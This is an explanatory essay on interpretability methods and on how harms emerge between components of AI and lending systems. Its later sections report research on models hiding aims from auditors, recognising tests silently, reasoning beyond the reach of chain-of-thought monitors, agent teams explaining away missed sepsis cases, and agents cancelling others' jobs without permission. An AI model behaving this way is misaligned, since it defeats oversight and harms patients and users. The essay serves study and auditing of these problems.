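The obvious parts to study are neurons, the individual hidden units. Some are easy to understand, such as neurons in image networks that respond only to curves, but others respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the most famous of these, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

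In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation of how a network can store more features than it has hidden units, which they call superposition. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and treat each feature as a direction in the space of the hidden units' values. A network can fit in the extra features if their directions overlap. In one experiment, they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

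The arithmetic is easier with three features. Suppose a network has two hidden units and stores heavy debt ($f_1$), a recent move ($f_2$) and self-employment ($f_3$) in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The hidden units then hold $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each feature lowers the readings of the other two, an effect called interference.

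| Applicant | $(f_1, f_2, f_3)$ | $h$ | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt only | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Debt and a recent move | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The reading is perfect when only one feature is present, but when two are present, each appears at half its strength. An applicant with all three produces the same hidden values as an applicant with none, so no later layer can distinguish them. The first hidden unit is also ambiguous by itself, since its value is 0.5 both for someone with heavy debt and a recent move and for someone with half as much debt and nothing else.

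In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and find that a dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point. If every colour contains at most two of the three primaries, each point stands for only one colour. Superposition therefore works when few features are present at once. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the features barely interfere with each other, rather like Simon's insulated rooms.

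But the guarantees are much weaker for the worst case than for the typical one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with well-spread directions in $d$ dimensions, a network can tell which features are present in nearly all combinations of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features, where $n$ is the total number of features. If this must hold for every combination, the limit is only about $\sqrt d$ features.

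### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, or how many there are. Researchers look for them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. They run the original network on a great many inputs and record the vector $h$ of values at one layer each time. The autoencoder processes each vector in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

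The encoder turns $h$ into $z$, a list of numbers called latents that is usually much longer than $h$. The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ by multiplying each column of $D$ by its latent and adding up the results. Training adjusts $W_e$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activation, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. If this works, each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. A person or a language model then examines the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of it. To test the description, researchers raise or lower the latent inside the original network and check whether the output changes accordingly.

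Anthropic trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33.5 million latents. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the autoencoders captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer studied. Some latents responded to deception, bias or security flaws in code, and changing selected latents altered the model's text as expected. Anthropic's researchers still thought that a full inventory would contain orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

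The sparsity penalty can also produce parts that don't match the features, a fault called absorption. Suppose a network has a direction $w_1$ for people born abroad and a perpendicular direction $w_2$ for people born in Turkey, so that $h = w_1 + w_2$ for a Turkish-born applicant. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs both to rebuild this vector, so its penalty is $2\lambda$. A second autoencoder could have a "Turkey" latent whose column is $w_1 + w_2$, and a "born abroad" latent that switches off for people born in Turkey. It would rebuild every vector equally well, with a penalty of only $\lambda$ for this applicant. The penalty therefore favours the second autoencoder, but an auditor who monitored its "born abroad" latent would miss every Turkish-born applicant.

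Researchers found a real example in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word encoded its first letter instead.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of the features present does not explain how they lead to an output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed a way to trace the connections for a single prompt:

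1. They train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the input.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and substitute the transcoders for the layers they imitate. At each point they add an "error node" that supplies whatever the transcoders got wrong, so the final output matches the original.
3. They copy the attention pattern, which determines how much each earlier word influences a later one, from the original run.
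4. They calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output, and drop the weak links from the resulting graph.
5. They change some of the latents in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

Suppose a mortgage chatbot tells a freelancer that she is unlikely to qualify. The graph might show a path from "freelance" to a latent for irregular income, and from there to "unlikely". If another strong path led from her surname through a latent for nationality, the lender would have serious reason to investigate.

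The error nodes make the graph match the model even where the researchers have explained nothing. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through at least one error node, compared with 63 per cent for an earlier design. The graphs don't explain the attention pattern at all. In case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that they had gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these successes covered a small fraction of what the model was doing.

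Tracing adds information that descriptions of latents miss. In a preliminary test from May 2026, a language model had to pick which of three to five similar-looking latents would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each latent most strongly. When it also saw the later latents that each one affected, its score improved to 0.381, which is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

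### Networks trained to be sparse

Developers can instead make the original network easier to take apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers deleted every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well, which is consistent with Søgaard's claim that size makes models hard to read. When the researchers deleted only the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance collapsed. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task.

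*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in an ordinary network.

Sparse networks are probably better suited to scoring models than to chatbots. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would make a network of a given size much less capable, because language contains so many rare features. One partial solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden values, and use the readable sparse model to study the ordinary one. An auditor would then have to check that the translation preserved what she was looking for.

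### A defence of neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, argues that he and his colleagues misread it. Nearly all neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, had seemed incoherent. When the architecture was improved, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of them became easy to interpret. Cammarata has also done a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, looking at "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range). He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of them have one main function and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

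Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a single function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

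Even if researchers could read individual neurons, they would have many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at any one time. When they kept only about the strongest 8 per cent of one model's neuron activations, its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each needed per token (a word or piece of a word). That share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the largest model still needed more neurons per token.

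Cammarata's case against arbitrary mixing is fairly strong, and auditors would avoid many of the problems with autoencoders if it holds. It helps less with claim 8. In a network with a million neuron poles, the 2 per cent that nobody understands amounts to 20,000 poles. Another blogger, testingthewaters (2026), welcomes Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but notes that researchers wanted interpretability partly to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

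### Comparisons with simpler methods

A convincing description is weak evidence that researchers have found a real part of the network. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues discuss, people looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons and found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets. When the researchers used random directions instead of neurons, people found a pattern in 82 per cent. With randomly chosen sentences, they found one in 14 per cent.

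Researchers therefore compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods and with deliberately weakened versions of the autoencoders. One common simpler method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's hidden values that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a concept they have named.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a chess position from inside a model trained on chess games (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.98 for linear probes; 0.01 for an autoencoder trained on a random, untrained network |
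| Predict from a latent's description when it will be active (maximum 1) | 0.90 | 0.87 for autoencoders with some directions fixed at, or held near, random values |
| Make a model write about a given concept without spoiling the text (maximum 2) | 0.165 | 0.894 for asking in the prompt; 0.239 for a direction computed from labelled examples |

The chess test is the most encouraging, since the autoencoder recovered much of what the trained network had learned and almost nothing from the untrained one. The second test is discouraging, because an autoencoder can apparently score highly without learning much about the directions. The autoencoder's poor result in the third test is partly due to how researchers chose its latents. When another team used human-supplied examples to label and select the latents, performance improved greatly but remained below that of prompting.

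Simple methods do better in these comparisons when the overseer already knows what to look for. Linear probes need a named target, whereas an autoencoder can suggest one that nobody had considered, like the asthma rule that Caruana's readable model exposed. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparisons do not measure this benefit.

### A change of priorities

Two leading laboratories, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith et al. announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to decompose models completely, but it now concentrates on work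 likely to help within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model's text does not reveal and finding the causes of incidents.

Lindsey argues that this work is urgent because monitors that only read a model's text may miss more than they used to. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they work through a problem, although this written reasoning was never fully reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, which leaves less for those monitors to read.

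Newer tools favor speed and readability over a complete list of a network's parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a vector of hidden values in ordinary English and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful ones, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

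Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal activations make more likely. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that more reliably picks up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) also interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, an October podcast from the trade publication Risk.net. A bank with access to a model's hidden values could use such a monitor to send suspicious cases to an employee. The bank would need to know how many bad cases the monitor misses and whether a simple probe would catch more, but it would not need to explain the whole model.

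### Does the model use a protected attribute?

A network may represent an attribute without using it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned a user's gender when it could be inferred from the conversation, but this doesn't show that gender affected the answers. To establish that, someone has to change the network's representation of gender and see whether the answers change.

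Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with classifiers that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They chose training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifiers learned to rely on gender. They traced which latents affected the guesses, and a person read descriptions of those latents and switched off the ones unrelated to profession. In a small model, Pythia-70M, the person switched off 55 of 67 latents. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, whereas switching off the same number at random left it at 24.4. In Gemma-2-2B the improvement was smaller, from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent, and a simpler classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 86.7.

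This is good evidence that the classifiers used gender and that editing made them rely on it less. But the person editing knew what to look for, and the researchers had planted an unusually strong cue.

Suppose the lender does the same with its scoring network, suppressing the direction for sex, and 3 per cent of decisions change. If suppressing random directions changes almost none, the lender has found a problem. If suppressing the direction for sex instead changes no decisions, the network may ignore sex, the lender may have the wrong direction, or a more specific latent may have absorbed part of the information. Other inputs, such as working hours, might also be acting as proxies for sex.

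### Proving that something is absent

A failed search is especially weak evidence if the search method cannot read overlapping features. Shi and colleagues give an example with a single hidden unit that stores two features, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Let $f_1$ be 1 if a chatbot's user has mentioned a pregnancy and $f_2$ be 1 if she has mentioned military service, and suppose each happens independently in 1 per cent of conversations. Since both features contribute equally to the variance of $h$, the best linear probe can explain only half the variance in $f_1$, however rare the features are. An auditor who required 80 per cent would conclude that the model does not store pregnancy. But a simple rule, "pregnant if $h$ is above zero", fails only when a user mentions both, and explains

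$$1 - \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 99\%$$

of the variance. Later layers of the network can apply such a rule.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that proving a model will never deliberately deceive would take a list of all its features and a check that none of them, alone or in combination, produces deception. No one has such a list for a large model. Even when an autoencoder explains most of the variance, the remainder may not be harmless. When Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens to isolate one component of the vectors for various concepts, it typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore explain more than 90 per cent of the variance and miss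 most of what affects the answer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, so the models could have passed a test that consisted only of questions.

Auditors looking for a hidden aim can at least measure how often they succeed by practising on models that colleagues have deliberately trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that automated auditors did better on such a benchmark with the natural-language descriptions. Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helps auditors discover behaviours trained into a model.

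Success rates of this kind make a negative result informative. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden aim. Their method finds 80 per cent of planted aims and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of innocent models. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The calculation assumes that hidden aims that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as those researchers plant. If the method would find only 20 per cent of accidental aims, the chance falls to 8.6 per cent, hardly lower than before the audit. Nobody can measure the detection rate for accidental aims directly without a collection of models in which such aims arose and were later discovered.

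## Harms that arise between the parts

Even a complete account of what a lender's network has learned would not show that the lender treats its applicants fairly. The main objection to judging a system part by part is that every part can be acceptable while the whole system is not.

Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass both a credit check and an affordability check. In both group A and group B, 50 of every 100 applicants pass each check, so an auditor who examines the checks separately finds equal pass rates. In group A, the same 50 people pass both. In group B, the results are independent, so only 25 of the 50 who pass the credit check also pass the affordability check. The lender therefore approves 50 per cent of group A but only 25 per cent of group B.

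The overall approval rate is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{score}) \times P(\text{check} \mid \text{score}),$$

where the last term is the share of people passing the score who also pass the check. It is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the tests' own pass rates don't reveal it. Two pass rates of 50 per cent are compatible with any approval rate from 0 to 50 per cent. The gap between the groups is therefore an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole that nobody can read off its parts taken singly. But it isn't hidden. Anyone with the lender's final decisions can count the approvals, whether or not they understand either test.

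### Fairness under composition

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this problem mathematically. They mostly used a standard called individual fairness, which requires people who are alike for a given purpose to have similar chances. If $D(u,v)$ measures how far two applicants differ in creditworthiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_u$ and $p_v$ are their chances of approval, the standard is

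$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v).$$

They proved that decision procedures that each meet such a standard can violate it in combination.

In one of their examples, a university's admissions office admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the fees and eight need help. The financial aid office cannot afford to help everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full aid package with the same probability, say 40 per cent. Both offices treat the students alike, but the two who can pay can certainly attend, while each of the others has a 40 per cent chance.

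Sometimes a person needs only one success from several attempts. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of getting a loan from any given bank. In another group, half the people are certain to get one and the other half have a 50 per cent chance, so the average is also 75 per cent. If everyone applies to two banks that decide independently, 93.75 per cent of the first group get at least one loan, but only 87.5 per cent of the second. A regulator who compared the groups would see a disparity that neither bank produces alone. Yet individuals' chances are now closer together, ranging from 75 to 100 per cent instead of 50 to 100. Whether this counts as unfair depends on whether the regulator cares about groups or individuals.

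The other part of the system may belong to someone else. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that advertises jobs on a website where sellers of household goods bid heavily for the attention of new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. Enough women then see it, but the increase is mostly among women without small children. The employer can't easily detect this, since it may have no lawful way to ask who is a mother. The website could solve the problem by randomly choosing which advertiser may bid for each visitor before either decides whether to bid, though it would then show fewer advertisements.

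Checking components separately can also raise false alarms. If one screening test passes 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, a second does the reverse, and the results are independent, 40 per cent of each group pass both. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that checks on single components cannot safely establish whether a system is fair.

### Where researchers measure

Most published measures of AI ethics apply to single components. Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 measures from 257 papers and found that 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output, 25.4 per cent users' interaction with the output and 16.2 per cent the data (a measure can fall into more than one category). About 90 per cent concern just four principles: fairness (46.4 per cent), transparency (21.1), privacy (14.2) and trust (10.6).

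To judge what such measures are worth, they borrow a chain of concepts from safety engineering. Applied to the lender, it might look like this:

| Link in the chain | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | An observable property of a component or system | How approvals are distributed across groups |
| Measure | A number that represents the attribute | The disparate-impact ratio |
| Criterion | The limit of what is acceptable | At least 0.8 |
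| Hazard | A condition outside that limit, from which harm can follow | One group regularly receives fewer loans |
| Harm | What people suffer as a result | Someone cannot repair her car and loses her job |

Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion, so for most of them a user would not know which values should cause concern. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring.

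Most measures of a full system concerned sustainability, such as total energy use, probably because an auditor can add up the electricity that each component consumes. The two tests show that she cannot add up the components' fairness in the same way.

The survey covers computing papers, almost all published before September 2023, and counts only quantitative measures. A lender that interviews refused applicants is studying harm directly, but the survey would not include its work. The figures therefore describe what computer scientists have published, and practice inside companies may be better or worse.

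### The argument from complexity

Some writers conclude more broadly that AI cannot be understood by analysing its parts at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI systems and their surroundings with insect colonies and financial markets. In such complex systems, interactions between many parts produce patterns that nobody designed, and a small change can have large effects. For example, algorithms that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then influence the next predictions. Failures can also spread, as when a power cut disables the internet connections that a power grid relies on and so causes more power cuts.

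Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from Simon, who wrote in 1962 that inferring the whole from its parts is "not a trivial matter". This is a much weaker claim than saying the inference is impossible, and Simon's idea of near-decomposability explains why people often succeed at it.

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that experts can predict what a merely complicated machine will do by taking it apart, but nobody can infer the behaviour of a complex system by studying its elements in isolation. Paz therefore thinks that better risk assessments cannot fix laws that sort AI systems into risk categories. In an imagined case, a regulator imposes strict duties on high-risk systems for decisions such as hiring and credit. A firm responds by splitting its system into a filter, a recommendation model, a human reviewer and a final check, each of which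 falls below the legal threshold. Every component passes its audit, but their interaction still produces discrimination.

Paz says this pattern recurs in practice but doesn't document a real case. The manoeuvre is plausible, and the European Commission's draft guidelines are already meant to prevent it by treating systems that jointly influence a decision as one. Paz's proposed remedy also weakens the more sweeping claim, because a regulator who monitored the outcomes of the whole process would see the discrimination and could then look for the combination of steps that causes it. Complexity hides the discrimination only from an auditor who studies each part without studying how the parts combine.

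Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act early and on a large scale, revise rules as evidence arrives, and require less evidence before intervening when a failure could spread. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most useful before anyone knows how bad the disease is. If a fault reaches twice as many systems each week, a ten-week delay multiplies the number affected by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, whereas the burden of ten weeks of precautions is only about ten times that of one week. Paz wants regulators to map the people and incentives around a decision, simulate a rule before adopting it, watch for side effects such as small firms leaving the market, and keep the power to change course.

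The case for acting on limited evidence depends on harm multiplying as it spreads from one system to another. A wrongly refused loan does not cause a wrong refusal at another bank, so a regulator can usually wait for better figures about a single lender's model. An agent with access to payment systems or power stations is a better candidate for early action. Kolt and colleagues similarly say that systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

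### Control loops

Engineers have long had to prevent accidents in systems too interconnected to assess part by part. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of their discipline, system safety, calls it "the management of hazards" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). She holds that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because accidents often result from interactions between people, organisations and machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI.

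Dobbe's examples include a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the driver, who was supposed to take over if needed, was looking at her phone. Investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause. But they also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers, and failing to counter the complacency that automation encourages, all of which would have remained problems with a different driver.

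Leveson's approach still divides a system, but by control and feedback instead of by component. An investigator asks who is supposed to keep the system out of a dangerous state, what they can do about it, and how they find out what is happening. In the lender's case, a senior manager sets the cut-off and the rules for review. The model and the employees apply them, and information about the results returns to her. Dobbe lists four conditions for control, which the lender could fail to meet in different ways:

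| Condition | What the manager needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A limit on how many good borrowers the lender refuses in each group | Her only target is the total default rate |
| Action | Power to move the cut-off, require manual review or suspend the model | The vendor's contract forbids changes |
| Observability | Repayments, appeals and results of planted errors | She sees repayments only from people the lender approved |
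| Model | An accurate understanding of the lending process, including the scoring model's behaviour | She relies on tests of an old version |

A broken feedback loop can cause harm even when every component works as intended. Suppose 15 per cent of seasonal workers would default, but the training data contain few of them and the model predicts 25 per cent. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, so it refuses them all. Without loans, they can't show by repaying that the prediction is too high, so the vendor has no reason to change it when it retrains the model. The credit files are accurate, the model predicts well for the people who get loans, and the employees apply the cut-off correctly. The manager sees no errors because the lender has turned away everyone affected.

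She can get feedback on the model's refusals by approving 200 randomly chosen seasonal workers despite their scores. About 50 will default if the model is right, but only about 30 if the true rate is 15 per cent, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. She does not have to know why the model is wrong, but she does have to suspect that it is, and repayments take time to arrive. Until she has the results, the lender will keep refusing other seasonal workers, an example of what Leveson classifies as a control action applied for too long.

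Dobbe uses the same conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk system used illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards, and its designers did not consider what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe argues that if they had, they would have seen the need for constraints that rule out unjustified accusations, including a proper way to contest them.

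Control can also weaken slowly. Leveson warns that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, particularly under pressure to cut costs. The lender's employees might have ten minutes for each file in the first year and one minute in the third, without anybody breaking a rule. If they began catching a smaller share of planted errors, the manager would have a warning before many applicants suffered.

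Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI makes good models of control difficult to build. Whoever models the control loop also decides whose losses count, so Dobbe wants the people at risk to take part. Another of Leveson's lessons, that "blame is the enemy of safety", conflicts with the wish to identify a culprit. An employee who expects punishment may hide a mistake that the manager needs to learn about. Dobbe proposes agreeing in advance how the organisation will judge mistakes and who will judge them, so that people can report problems and still be accountable.

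### Teams of agents

Recent experiments with AI agents allow a direct comparison between a part and the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to single agents and to teams of nine, all running on the same model. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among the other eight, which acted as programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them without treating anyone else would cost

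$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to favour.

Teams generally gave more weight to cost than single agents did. Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, while the gap for Sonnet 4.6 was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

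The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

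Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and group chats helped only some teams. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with single agents. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document stating the safety requirements of the whole system and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and came close for most models on the news task. A similar arrangement worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals.

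These results fit Dobbe's conditions well, since the safety lead had a goal for the whole system, a reason to observe it and the power to act. However, they come only from Anthropic's models, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard. A team that catches fewer cases also spends less, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how to balance catching cases against spending.

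### Agents with different users

Appointing a lead is harder when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents that each served one user but shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, the teams did worse than a single coordinator that served everyone, although the gap varied and sometimes disappeared for particular models.

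In the computing task, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Larger teams were also less active. When the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running some other models cancelled or cut back their neighbours' jobs without permission.

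The group orders failed for a different reason. One user would make a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of completed orders, her request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. An auditor who checked only the sender would find nothing wrong. In Dobbe's terms, observability had failed, and the most effective remedies restored it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agents followed the request in 73 per cent of reruns. The figure was 46 per cent when nothing was changed and 47 per cent when only a lead agent could check out.

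A lead did help with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients an alternative or a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clear instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent with a coordinator. An overseer therefore has to find out where control fails before choosing a remedy. Paliskara and colleagues add that when agents meet on a shared platform, nobody may be able to appoint a lead or issue instructions.

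### When every part makes the same choice

Agents can cause a collective problem without neglecting anything or interfering with each other. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 50 agents chose between roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. One driver might sensibly react to the warning, but these agents used the same model and reacted alike. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

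Better information may not solve this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received only correct evidence and still used a shared service inefficiently. When every agent received the same additional input, their choices stayed aligned. Giving each agent its own random number worked better in a related task because it let identical agents choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole populations of agents and reporting who bears the costs.

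Lenders that buy the same scoring model could create a similar problem. If two lenders use independent models that each approve half of all applicants, 75 per cent of people who apply to both will get at least one loan. If both lenders use the same model and cut-off, only 50 per cent will, because both will refuse the same people. A regulator who inspected only one lender would find a 50 per cent approval rate whether or not the lenders shared a model.
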